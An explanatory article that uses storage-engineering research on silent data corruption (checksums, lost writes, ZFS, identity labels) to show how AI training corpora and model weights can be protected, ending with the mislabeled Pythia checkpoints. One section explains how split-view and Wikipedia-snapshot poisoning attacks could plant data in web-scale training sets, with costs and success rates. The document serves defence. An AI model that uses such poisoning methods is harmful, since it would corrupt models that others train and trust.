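# Silent data corruption in storage as a model for undetected corruption of AI training data and model weights

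## How stored data goes wrong without an error message

Silent data corruption is an error in data that no part of the computer system has reported. A disk can return different bytes from the ones a program wrote, and the program will keep using them because it received no error. Storage engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and their main defenses are checksums, identity checks, periodic re-reading and redundant copies.

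AI developers store two kinds of files that need the same protection. The training corpus is the text or other data from which a model learns. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that make up the finished model. A small change in either rarely stands out, since a training program reads whatever numbers a file holds. Because both are files, storage engineers' methods carry over quite well, but they have limits. A checksum can prove that bytes have not changed since it was computed, but not that they were correct to begin with.

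### The path of one block

A file system, the software that organises a disk into named files, handles data in blocks, commonly of 4 KB (4,096 bytes). When a program saves a block, the block starts in main memory. The file system picks a place for it on the disk and records that place in its metadata, which also holds details such as file names and sizes. Device drivers then send the block over a bus or cable to the drive, and the drive's built-in software, its firmware, writes it to the medium. Many hard disks divide the medium into sectors of 512 bytes, so a 4 KB block fills eight of them. A read follows the same route in reverse.

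*Analyzing the Effects of Disk-Pointer Corruption* (Bairavasundaram, Rungta and colleagues) points out that faults can enter anywhere on this route. Some arise before the block has left memory, when a memory chip flips a bit or a bug in the file system puts the wrong bytes into the block. Every later stage then works correctly but passes on the wrong bytes. An earlier paper, *Limiting Trust in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Rungta and colleagues, 2006), notes that data produced by a buggy file system may therefore carry a valid checksum.

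A buggy driver can issue a request with bad data or bad parameters, and bus controllers have reported requests as complete when they were not. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook chapter *Data Integrity and Protection* describes another case, in which a faulty bus alters a block in transit and the drive stores the altered version.

The drive itself can also corrupt data. Modern drives and their controllers run hundreds of thousands of lines of low-level code, according to *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, a 2008 study by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues of systems made by the storage company NetApp. Bugs in that code, or a badly timed power failure, cause three kinds of faulty write. *Parity Lost and Parity Regained*, by Krioukov, Bairavasundaram and colleagues, defines them as follows.

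In a *torn write*, the drive writes only some of the block's sectors, often because it lost power partway through. In a *lost write*, the firmware reports success without having written anything, so the old contents remain. The NetApp study describes a drive model that did this. When the storage system sent a command to flush the cache (the small memory where a drive holds data before writing it to the medium), the drive sometimes returned success with the data still in the cache, and the data was lost if the drive then lost power. A *misdirected write* puts the right data at the wrong address, so the intended address keeps its old contents and the new data overwrites the block at the other address.

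A block written to the right sectors can still decay there. *Bit rot* is the gradual change of stored bits as the medium physically decays, though people also use the term loosely for any unnoticed decay of stored data. A *latent sector error* occurs when a sector becomes unreadable, for instance because of a scratch, and nobody finds out until the next attempt to read it. If somebody opens a file only once a year, such an error can stay hidden for months.

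Solid state drives (SSDs), which have replaced hard disks in many machines, have no platters to scratch but suffer from much the same faults. *Evaluating File System Reliability on Solid State Drives* (Jaffer, Maneas and colleagues, 2019) describes an additional one. An SSD keeps an internal map from the addresses that the file system uses to physical locations in flash memory, and damage to that map can make the drive return wrong or erased data without warning. When a block is only partly written, the unwritten part still holds older data on a hard disk but may hold zeros on an SSD. In laboratory tests that the paper cites, power faults left only the first three eighths or the first seven eighths of a block written.

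### Why ordinary RAID does not notice

A drive stores an error-correcting code with each sector, a few extra bits that let it detect damage and often repair it. If the damage is too great, the drive returns an error instead of data. The drive therefore detects latent sector errors and most decay of the medium when it reads the affected sectors. These cases are easy to handle because the system receives an error and can fetch the data from another copy.

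However, the code only shows that a sector still holds what the drive wrote there. It still matches the data when a misdirected write puts a block at the wrong address, when the bus damages a block before the drive writes it, and when a lost write leaves the old block in place.

RAID (redundant array of inexpensive disks) is the standard way to survive a failed disk, and it is tempting to assume that it covers these cases too. In its common form it adds to each group of data blocks a parity block, computed with the exclusive-or operation ⊕, which gives 1 wherever an odd number of its inputs have a 1. With three data disks:

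P = D1 ⊕ D2 ⊕ D3

For example, if three disks hold the four-bit blocks D1 = 1010, D2 = 0110 and D3 = 0011, the parity block is P = 1111. If the second disk reports an error, the system computes D1 ⊕ D3 ⊕ P = 0110 to recover D2. But if the second disk returns 0111 and reports no error, an ordinary read passes the wrong value to the program, because it does not check the other disks or the parity. Even a comparison of all four blocks would show only that they are inconsistent, since an error in any one of them could explain the mismatch.

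Parity can no longer repair D2 if a program now overwrites D1 with 0001 and the system computes fresh parity from the blocks on disk, including the bad one: 0001 ⊕ 0111 ⊕ 0011 = 0101. All four blocks now agree, the last trace of the correct D2 is gone, and reconstruction would return 0111. Krioukov and colleagues call this parity pollution. They built a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of reads, writes and a single disk error, and applied it to RAID with no further protection. RAID depends on the drive to report errors, and they concluded that such a system protects against latent sector errors but none of the other faults.

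### When the damage is in the metadata

Corruption can also damage the record of where a block is stored, even if every byte of the data is intact.

Suppose a file's metadata contains a pointer to its data at address 1000, and a fault changes that pointer to 7000. The block at 1000 is undamaged, but the file no longer points to it. A program that opens the file receives whatever is at 7000, perhaps part of another user's file. If the program then saves the file, it overwrites the other file's data.

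To see how a real file system copes with this, Bairavasundaram and colleagues, in their pointer study, deliberately changed pointers in NTFS, the standard Windows file system, one at a time. In 133 of 360 experiments, the whole file system could no longer be opened, which is at least noticeable. In 8 experiments, the file system overwrote the contents of users' files with other data.

### Four defences and three classes of corruption

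A *checksum* is a short value that the system computes from a block and stores, then computes again when it reads the block. If the two values differ, the data has changed. An *identity check* tests whether a block is the one the program asked for, which a checksum alone can't show because the wrong block can be intact. *Scrubbing* means reading all stored data at intervals to find errors before anybody needs the data. *Redundancy* allows repair, either from a second copy or from parity, which the system can use to rebuild a block once it has identified the bad one.

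NetApp's systems combined all four. Next to each 4 KB block they stored 64 bytes of integrity information, which included a checksum of the block and a note of its identity, such as "inode 5 at offset 100" (an inode is the file system's record of one file). Bairavasundaram and colleagues sorted the corruption they found by the check that exposed it:

| Class | Possible causes | What detects it | When |
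|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum mismatch | Damaged bits, a torn write, or a misdirected write that landed on this block | The checksum stored with the block | Any read of the disk |
| Identity discrepancy | A lost write, or a misdirected write that should have reached this block | The identity stored with the block | Reads by the file system |
| Parity inconsistency | Damage in memory, a lost or misdirected write, a wrong parity calculation | Comparison of the data with the parity | Scrubs only |

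The classes do not correspond neatly to causes. A lost write can appear as either of the last two, depending on which check detects it first. NetApp's scrubs could not test identity because they ran in the RAID layer, and only the file system could identify the file a block belonged to. A block that was already wrong when the storage system received it and computed its checksum, identity and parity passes every test, and no row of the table covers it.

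### What there is to protect in AI

A training corpus passes through several stored forms before training, each computed from the one before, so damaged data at one stage becomes input to the next. The storage studies above are about disks, not corpora, so matching their fault types to these files is an inference, though a small one.

Training data starts as raw documents, often pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, gives a typical procedure for collecting the newest pages, which is to look up the Turkish records in each monthly crawl's index and download only the byte ranges that contain them. A byte range is a kind of pointer, so if an index entry held the range of a different record, the download would return an intact but wrong page.

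Filtering and deduplication follow. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), the developers used rules to clean web pages, grouped near-identical pages and kept one from each group. This is sensible for training, but it leaves no spare copy of a page in the finished web corpus to compare with. Any spare copy would be in the raw data.

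The content of a training corpus can depend on metadata as well as text. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) describes search models whose developers started from about 1.4 billion pairs of queries and documents. They kept the poor pairs in the dataset but gave every pair a true-or-false quality flag, a column for finding duplicates and a relevance score. The training program used these labels to filter the set down to 665 million pairs. One flipped flag can drop a good pair or let in a bad one, and a checksum over the text alone would not detect the change.

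Shortly before training, developers turn the text into tokens and write these as numbers into *shards*, the files that make up a large dataset or checkpoint. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a simple format used for a small Spanish cybersecurity model. Each token is a 16-bit integer in a binary file, and each training phase has its own directory of such files. A flipped bit changes a token's number, quite possibly to that of another valid token. A shard in the wrong directory would reach the model in the wrong phase even if its contents were intact, much like a misdirected write.

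Training then produces *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's weights saved at particular steps. A checkpoint usually also includes the optimizer state, the running quantities that the training algorithm needs to continue. Developers go back to a checkpoint after a crash, so a bad one can damage all the training that follows. The last item is the released weights, which other people download, copy and convert on machines that the developer never sees.

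Damage to model weights is hard to spot by eye because weights are floating-point numbers, and nearly every pattern of bits represents a valid number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, a flip in the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 to about 0.504, which looks like any other weight. A flip in the highest exponent bit changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may well wreck the model's output and so make the error noticeable.

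### Two meanings of one term

"Silent data corruption" has two meanings, and only the first has appeared so far. In the NetApp study, it means data on disk that became corrupted without the drive or any other hardware detecting it. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, a 2021 report from Facebook by Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, it means that a processor computes wrongly without any sign in the logs, so that 2 × 3 may come out as 5. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a paper on a tool for finding such processors, says the term was coined for processor defects and bugs, although storage engineers were using it in their own sense by 2008. The literature on AI training mostly uses the processor meaning, including two papers on training language models, *LLM-PRISM* (2026) and *TrainSDC* (2026).

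Processor faults and storage faults can be hard to tell apart from outside. Dixit and colleagues traced a case in which a faulty processor computed the size of a compressed file as zero. The software treated the file as empty and never wrote out its contents. To users this looked like data loss in storage, but the disks were working correctly. The difference matters because a checksum computed after the processor's error will match the wrong result, so later checks won't detect the error.

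From here on, *silent data corruption* covers both storage corruption and computation errors. *Storage corruption* means that storage received correct data and returned different data. A *computation error* is a wrong result from a faulty processor, which storage may then preserve unchanged. *Data poisoning* is a separate problem, in which someone deliberately inserts or alters training data to change what a model learns. However, an intruder who edits a stored file can leave bytes that no longer match their checksum, just as a failing disk can. A careful intruder would also change the checksum, as Bairavasundaram and colleagues warned in 2006.

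## Putting checksums on a training corpus

How well a checksum protects a training corpus depends on when it is computed, how much data it covers, which function it uses, and where it is stored.

A program hashes each file with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, as soon as the first complete copy exists and before any cleaning. It writes the hash to a manifest, a list of files and their hashes that is stored separately from the files. Every program that later reads the file recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and stops if the two differ. A processing step that produces new files also produces a new manifest for them.

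### Choosing the function

Every checksum is shorter than its data, so some different files must share the same value. Weak checksum functions give the same value to files that differ in ordinary ways. The simplest ones in *Data Integrity and Protection* add up the bytes or combine them with exclusive-or. If two neighbouring bytes, 3 and 5, change places, their sum is still 8, so an additive checksum still matches. The Fletcher checksum detects the swap by keeping a second total, to which it adds the first total after each byte. For 3 then 5, the second total is 3 + 8 = 11, and for 5 then 3 it is 5 + 8 = 13.

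A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a little stronger. It treats the data as one binary number, divides it by a fixed value and keeps the remainder. CRC-32, which keeps a 32-bit remainder, detects any single flipped bit. If a fault scrambles a file at random, the new remainder matches the old one with probability 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. If faults scrambled a million files this way, the chance that any of them would pass the check would be about 1 in 4,300.

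CRC-32 is enough to detect accidental corruption, but it is easy to forge. Someone who changes a sentence in a document can calculate which four bytes to alter elsewhere so that the CRC-32 stays the same. With SHA-256, changing one bit of the input changes about half of the 256 output bits in a way that looks random, and nobody has published a practical method of constructing a different file with a given hash. MD5, an older function that some dataset hosts still use, also detects accidents, but since 2004 attackers have known how to make pairs of different files with the same MD5 value.

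SHA-256 takes more processor time than CRC-32, though not much by the standards of AI training. Twenty trillion tokens at four bytes each fill 80 TB. At one gigabyte a second, a plausible rate on recent hardware, a single processor core would hash them in about 22 hours, and many cores can share the work.

Dataset builders also use hashes as names for records, which requires longer hashes than detecting damage does. A damage check compares a record only with its own earlier hash, but a name must differ from the names of all other records. For *n* records and a hash of *k* bits, the chance that any two share a value is roughly *n*²/2^(*k*+1). *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) uses this formula for a tool that hashes every training record with SHA-256. For Xue's 220,000 records, it gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷. With a 32-bit checksum, it gives more than 5, which is the expected number of clashing pairs rather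 than a probability. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of texts from German academic websites, uses the first 128 bits of SHA-256 hashes to name 786 million web texts. The chance of a clash is still only about 10⁻²¹.

### Records, shards and the whole dataset

A single hash of an entire dataset shows that something has changed, but not what, and checking it requires reading the whole dataset. A hash for each shard narrows the damage to one file, which the owner can replace. A hash for each record identifies the damaged document and stays valid when somebody regroups the records into new shards, but it takes more space. The median web page in Idahl and colleagues' dataset has 337 tokens, perhaps 1.4 KB of text, so a 32-byte hash adds about 2% to its size, while the same hash adds a negligible amount to a one-gigabyte shard.

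A record's hash should cover its labels as well as its text, since a flipped quality flag can change whether the record is used for training. Xue's tool writes out all of a record's fields in a fixed order and hashes the result. Without a fixed order, two programs could give the same record different hashes because one listed the date before the title.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes it possible to check the whole dataset with one value and still find the damaged part. Here is one for four shards, S1 to S4, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end:

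```
                  root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
                 /                   \
        h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)        h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
         /          \            /          \
   h1 = H(S1)  h2 = H(S2)   h3 = H(S3)  h4 = H(S4)
```

Suppose a fault changes shard 3. Recomputing the tree now gives a different h3, and therefore a different h34 and a root that doesn't match the recorded one. One level down, h12 matches but h34 does not, and comparing h3 with its recorded value then locates the fault in shard 3. Swapping shards 2 and 3 also changes the root, even though both are intact, so the tree detects changes in shard order too.

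Someone who has only shard 3 can check it against a trusted root without downloading the other shards. They hash the shard, join the result to h4 and hash again, then join h12 to that and hash once more. The final hash should equal the root. The helper hashes h4 and h12 can come from an untrusted source, because a false value would produce the wrong root. With 1,024 shards, the check needs ten helper hashes.

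### Where the hash is kept

A checksum stored next to its block and written with it can't detect a lost write. If the drive reports success but never performs the write, the old block and its old checksum both remain, and they match. Recording the block's address doesn't help either, because the old block is at the right address. Reading back every block after writing it would expose the loss, but *Data Integrity and Protection* points out that this doubles the number of disk operations.

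ZFS, a file system from Sun Microsystems, detects lost writes by keeping each block's checksum in the parent block that points to it. If the drive loses a write, the parent holds the checksum of the new data but the disk returns the old data, so the checksum doesn't match. The scheme fails only if the drive loses the writes to both the block and its parent. Parent blocks are checksummed the same way, so the whole file system forms a hash tree.

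The same thing can happen to a corpus, though this is an inference from disk blocks to shards. Suppose a developer removes private data from shard 17 and uploads the new version with a small checksum file beside it. If the upload silently fails, the old shard and the old checksum file remain and still match. A manifest that the cleaning program wrote to a different system would reveal the failure. That system should also have different passwords and permissions, so that an intruder who can edit the shards can't edit the manifest. The root of a hash tree is only 32 bytes long, so it is easy to keep copies in several places.

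In *End-to-end Data Integrity for File Systems* (2010), Zhang, Rajimwale and colleagues tested how well ZFS copes with damage. They first flipped bits at random positions in nine kinds of block on disk. ZFS detected every corruption and never returned bad data. It also repaired the damage whenever a good copy was left. By default, ZFS kept two or three copies of its metadata but only one of file contents, so when file contents were corrupted, it could only report an error.

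They then flipped bits in memory, with much worse results. ZFS checked a block when it read it from disk, but not again while the block stayed in memory. If a bit flipped after the first read, the next read returned the bad data. To test writes, they corrupted a block after the program had saved it but before ZFS sent it to disk, a gap of up to 30 seconds. ZFS then computed a checksum over the damaged block and stored both, so the block passed every later check. Flips in the metadata that ZFS held in memory sometimes crashed the whole system.

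Zhang and colleagues cite a study of a large fleet of servers in which more than 8% of the memory modules had bit errors each year. Error-correcting memory repairs most of these errors, but many cheaper machines lack it. *Zettabyte Reliability with Flexible End-to-end Data Integrity*, a later paper by Zhang, Myers and colleagues, describes a modified version of ZFS that can protect data in memory as well as on disk. The goal was at most one undetected corruption per zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) read.

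A program that cleans a corpus may hold text in memory for much longer than 30 seconds before it writes and hashes the result. This is a good reason to hash each raw file on arrival and keep it. If the cleaned text later looks wrong, the developers can start again from verified raw files.

### Checking at both ends

The ZFS result is an example of a more general principle. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can work completely only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a communication system. The parts in between can do some of the work, but only to improve performance.

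"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. The disk at A may return wrong data, the software on either machine may make a mistake while copying, memory or a processor may fail, and the network may damage or lose a packet. Checksums inside the network deal only with network faults, so the two computers need a check of their own. After B has written the file, it reads the file back from its disk and computes the checksum. The transfer counts as complete only if this matches the checksum of the original at A. With this check, a more reliable network reduces the number of retries but doesn't make the final copy more correct.

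Saltzer and colleagues also describe what happened at MIT when programmers left this check out. Gateway computers linked several local networks, and a checksum protected each packet between gateways but not inside them. One gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million it copied between areas of memory. It sent the damaged packet on with a fresh, valid checksum. Over time, many source files of an operating system passed through this gateway. Some were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

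Intermediate checks still save time. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete in about 37% of attempts and a file of 1,000 in about 0.004%, so a program that could only resend the whole file would almost never finish sending the larger file. For the same reason, it's better to transfer a corpus with one hash per shard, so that only the bad shard has to be resent after a failure.

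For a training corpus, the two ends are the collector's first complete copy and the program that loads data into training. The checksums that a cloud provider computes on its own disks cover only part of the path between them. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, already recommends a check at the loading end. It advises developers to keep training data in a cryptographically signed database and to verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, it advises them to abort the run and audit the whole database.

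### Steps that change every byte on purpose

Unlike a file transfer, filtering, deduplication and tokenisation are meant to change the corpus, so hashes of the input can't verify the output. Tokenisation, for example, leaves almost none of the original bytes intact. Each step therefore has to check its input against the previous step's manifest, process the data and hash its output.

The developers also need a lineage record that connects the two manifests. For each output shard, it would list the hashes of the input shards, the code version, the settings and the hash of the result. Document counts from before and after the step are also useful. Idahl and colleagues report that 1.88 billion captured web pages became 786 million extracted texts and then 111 million unique ones. If a later run of the same code left only 90 million, every hash might still be valid, but the developers should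 investigate the drop.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Poolside tracks data lineage for two coding models, each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Poolside's systems register the intermediate result of every data processing step as an asset, along with the other assets it depends on. Each run has its own identifier, and its settings and inputs are kept as code in a single repository. Researchers can trace a token in a packed training shard back through deduplication, filtering and synthesis to the source document. They can also trace forward, for example to find which models used a faulty dataset.

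Such a record is most valuable for synthetic text, which a language model writes based on a source. The text may share little wording with its source, so comparing the two would be an unreliable way to recover the connection. About 13% of the training mix for the smaller Poolside model was synthetic. A lineage record alone doesn't prove that a document's bytes are still the ones the company collected, so each asset also needs a hash.

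Many pipelines lose the link between tokens and their source documents at tokenisation. According to Xue, two widely used tools, Datatrove's tokeniser and Megatron-LM's preprocessing script, discard document metadata when they pack the tokens into binary files. *OriginBlame* adds an index that stores each document's source and token count in packing order. If the first three documents have 300, 500 and 200 tokens, the third occupies tokens 801 to 1,000. The index is compact, but a single wrong count would shift the calculated position of every later document, so the index needs a hash as well.

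Xue built the tool to find and remove the work of contributors who withdraw their permission, and tested it on Chinese Wikipedia. The tool slowed one processing framework by 1.3 to 4.0% and another by 2.1 to 19.0%. With the second framework, the stored output grew by about a quarter to a third, because the tool also keeps names, licences and other details.

Xue also tested what happens when somebody edits data without updating the records, by changing 10% of the lines, deleting 5% and adding 5% new ones. Exact hashes still identified 85 to 87% of the lines. A second program compared the meaning of the remaining lines with the old records, which raised the total to 96 to 98%. That may be good enough to find an author but not to rule out corruption or tampering, which could also leave a line similar to the original.

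The NSA guidance recommends similar records with stronger protection. It says developers should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it, so an intruder without the key can't replace the data and forge a matching signature. If somebody permanently crops or resizes an image, for instance, the new version becomes a new entry in an append-only database, with a note of the change.

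### Datasets published as lists of links

So far, the person checking the corpus has had a copy of the original. But the publishers of many large datasets, especially image datasets, release only a list of web addresses with captions or labels, for reasons of copyright, privacy or storage cost. Each user then downloads the files, which may differ from what the publisher saw at the same addresses.

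Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit this. Internet domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them and put new images at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning. For $60 a year, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

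Their second attack targets snapshots. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and it copied the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would preserve the edit even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. A hash of the snapshot can't detect the false text, which is already there when Wikipedia computes the hash. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back and applying corrections by trusted editors. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

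Hashes work against split-view poisoning. The publisher adds the SHA-256 hash of each image to the dataset's list of image URLs, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted dataset publishers, the publishers of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers wrote a verification option for img2dataset, the most popular download program.

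Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. LAION-5B had hashes of each image's web address and caption, so they could not detect a replaced image.

Websites constantly resize and re-encode their images, so the defence also rejects many harmless files. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same under small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

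By 2025 official guidance included the main recommendations. In its document, the NSA tells publishers to attach a hash to all raw data in their lists and to download the files again periodically to check for changes. It tells users to check the hashes on download and discard any files that don't match.

Several datasets from 2026 follow this practice. *CHICO* (2026), a collection of cultural heritage records, comes with image addresses and checksums. *UMAMI* (2026), a set of food images and dietary tasks, gives addresses and hashes for images that users must fetch from the original source. Its documentation reports that five images were lost when other files overwrote them, and that three more have replacements that look similar but aren't byte-identical.

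*Public Battery Field Data* (2026) shows how a collector can handle files from many publishers. The project downloaded 7,209 files and found published checksums for 5,935, all of which matched. It recorded its own hashes for the other 1,274. Later users can check their copies against these hashes to confirm that they have the same files as the project, but not that the project received what the publisher intended.

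Rebuilding a dataset from links is still unreliable. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the DataComp image addresses attempted still returned a file. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt part of a dataset of disaster photographs, describes partial downloads and error pages sent in place of images. Its download program wrote each file under a temporary name and renamed it only once it was complete and verified. When an address failed, the program moved on to another from the list. Replacing failed addresses is a sensible way to reach a target of 100,000 images, but two people who do it months apart will end up with different datasets.

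The most detailed recent test comes from Idahl and colleagues, who publish links and hashes but not the texts. In August 2026 they tried to download a random sample of 20,000 of their own records. They could still fetch 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF files, but recovered the exact original text for only 5% and 8%, respectively. Age made a large difference, with 75% of the pages from June 2025 still available, compared with 19% of those from February 2013.

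Some of the mismatches came from the text recognition software rather than from changes on the web. Of the PDFs that could be downloaded, 56% were identical to the original files, yet only 36% of these identical files produced the same text as before. The software's output varies slightly between runs, so checking a hash of the text rejects many good files. A publisher can avoid this by providing hashes of both the original file and the text.

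No publisher has made a list of hashes for a fresh crawl of the open web, and the NSA guidance acknowledges that there is no original version to attach them to. The crawler computes the first hash from whatever the server sent.

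## Intact data under the wrong name

A program may request a model's checkpoint from step 3,000 and receive an undamaged copy of the one from step 143,000. A checksum that travels with the file will still match. A manifest that lists each file's name and hash is better, because checking against it reveals whether two files were swapped after it was written. But if the wrong file already had the requested name when the manifest was written, the manifest contains that file's hash, and every later check passes.

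An identity check can catch this if the data carries a label, such as a model name and a step number.

### Labels inside the block

In NetApp's systems, the 64 bytes stored with each block held such a label. Bairavasundaram and colleagues describe two ways the systems stored these bytes. The more expensive disks had 520-byte sectors, which left 64 spare bytes across the eight sectors of a block. The cheaper disks had ordinary 512-byte sectors, so the system used a ninth sector for the extra information. The 64 bytes also included a checksum of themselves, so that damage to the label could be detected.

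When a program reads the part of a file identified by inode 5, offset 100, the system first verifies the block's checksum, then compares the block's stored label with those two numbers. If the label is inode 9, offset 12, the block is intact but belongs to another file, and the system rebuilds the right block from parity.

The label also exposes lost writes, because NetApp's file system writes each new version of a block to a free location instead of overwriting the old one. If the drive loses the write, that location still holds old data from another file or offset, so the label does not match. In a file system that overwrites blocks in place, the old version would carry the right label, so labels would also need a version number.

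Identity checks found faults on only 365 of the 1.53 million disks in the study, but checksums had missed all of them. Identity checks also saved the data on the drive model that reported flushing its cache when it had not. NetApp recommended replacing a disk after the first such fault.

NetApp's scrubs couldn't test identity, so a block that nobody read through the file system never got this check. A scrub can also make a lost write permanent. After a lost write, the parity may reflect the new data while the disk still holds the old. The scrub then finds that every checksum is valid but the parity doesn't match the data. With only one parity disk, NetApp's system assumed the parity was wrong and recomputed it from the data blocks, which would erase the only information it could have used to rebuild the new data. With a second parity disk, the system can work out which block is bad.

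Many file systems have only a weaker check, a "magic number" that identifies a block's type, such as a directory. This check can detect a photograph stored where a directory should be, but it misses a misdirected write that replaces one directory block with another, because both blocks have the same type.

### How file systems react to damaged metadata

Prabhakaran (2006), in *IRON File Systems*, tested how five file systems cope when a disk partly fails. Random damage would mostly have hit file contents, so Prabhakaran built a driver beneath the file system that recognised each block's type and failed or corrupted one chosen type at a time. About 30 workloads and 10 to 20 block types gave roughly 400 relevant tests for each file system.

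The Linux file system ext3 checked the type of its superblock, which describes the file system as a whole, and of many blocks in its journal, a log of pending changes. It did little type checking on directories, on the bitmaps that record which blocks are in use, or on indirect blocks, which hold pointers to a large file's data. When a program deleted a file, ext3 changed the file's link count without checking that the count made sense, and a corrupted count could crash the whole system. Ext3 kept spare copies of the superblock but never updated them after creating the file system, so they were useless for recovery.

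ReiserFS, another Linux file system, checked more. Blocks in its main tree had a header that recorded their level in the tree, number of items and free space, and ReiserFS checked these values. Bitmaps and file contents had no type information, so ReiserFS never checked them.

Ext3 could also put the wrong data under a file's name without any corruption on the disk. In "ordered" mode, it is supposed to write a file's contents before committing the metadata that points to them. Prabhakaran found that when writing the contents failed, ext3 committed the metadata anyway. The file then pointed to whatever the disk already held at that location, perhaps old data from a deleted file.

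File systems also come with a repair program, usually called fsck, which runs before the file system is in use. It follows the pointers from every file, works out which blocks are in use, and corrects bitmaps and counts that disagree. It looks only for contradictions in the metadata, and as the course notes *Crash Consistency* (2026) point out, it doesn't deal with garbage data. If a fault swaps the pointers of two files of equal size, each block still belongs to exactly one file and all the counts are right, so fsck finds nothing to repair. Gunawi, in *Towards Reliable Storage Systems*, also found that some of the repairs were buggy.

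Loading a model usually involves a check of about the same strength, though this comparison is an inference. The software checks that the file contains arrays of numbers with the expected names and sizes. Any checkpoint of the model passes, and so does any checkpoint of another model with the same design.

### The Pythia checkpoints

The clearest documented example in AI is Pythia, a suite of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 to study how models change during training. The suite originally had eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each size, EleutherAI set out to train one model on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text, and another on a version of the Pile without duplicates. It published 154 checkpoints per model, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000.

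EleutherAI published the models with 2.8 billion parameters five times, in different formats and after a complete retraining of the suite. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compared the files:

| Generation | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: `pythia-2.7b` | No fault noticed | No fault noticed |
| 2: `pythia-2.8b-v0` | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
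| 3: `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b` | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4: `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1` | All checkpoints are identical, and nearly the same as the deduplicated model's final one | No fault noticed |
| 5: `pythia-2.8b` | Single-file versions: same fault as generation 4. Sharded version: copies of the deduplicated model's checkpoint at the same step | No fault noticed |

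To compare two checkpoints, Li joined all of a model's weights into one long list, θ, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The two sound models in generation 2 had a similarity of about 0.45. The "standard" checkpoints in generation 4 had a similarity of more than 0.99 to the final deduplicated model, which is far too high for them to have come from a separate training run.

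These faults could mislead a researcher. Anyone who used generation 4 to study how the standard model acquired some ability would find it fully present at step 0, before any training. In generation 5, two people who requested the same checkpoint could receive different models, depending on which file format their software loaded. Anyone who used the sharded files to measure the effect of removing duplicates would be comparing a model with itself.

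File hashes did not reveal the error. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, records a SHA-256 hash for every large file. EleutherAI's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, the record of one upload to the `pythia-2.8b` repository, lists a hash and a size of 5,684,693,096 bytes. A user can check that hash to confirm that a download matches the upload, but not that the upload was the right model.

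Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, describes a check that caught this problem. The study compared eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia sizes to find out when during training a model's internal signals begin to influence its output. Before using any file, Xun's software hashed its weights and required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash. Training changes the weights at every step, so two checkpoints with the same hash can't both be labeled correctly. The 2.8B model failed the check before the study had produced any results with it. Xun discarded the affected manifests and switched to a version that had passed, pinned to a fixed revision. According to Xun, a user separately reported in March 2026 that the checkpoints from step 0 to step 6,300 were the same.

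Xun points out that checking file sizes or whether a model loads would not have revealed the fault. However, the rule would miss the sharded files in generation 5, because they are copies of the sister model's checkpoints at matching steps and so all differ from one another. Finding them also requires comparing hashes between the two models.

### Which data the 2.8B model saw

Li mainly wanted to know whether the deduplicated model had the right name. Researchers tracing the origins of open models suspected that EleutherAI had mistakenly trained it on the standard Pile. If so, its weights could be intact and its checkpoints in the right order, and only the description of its training data would be false.

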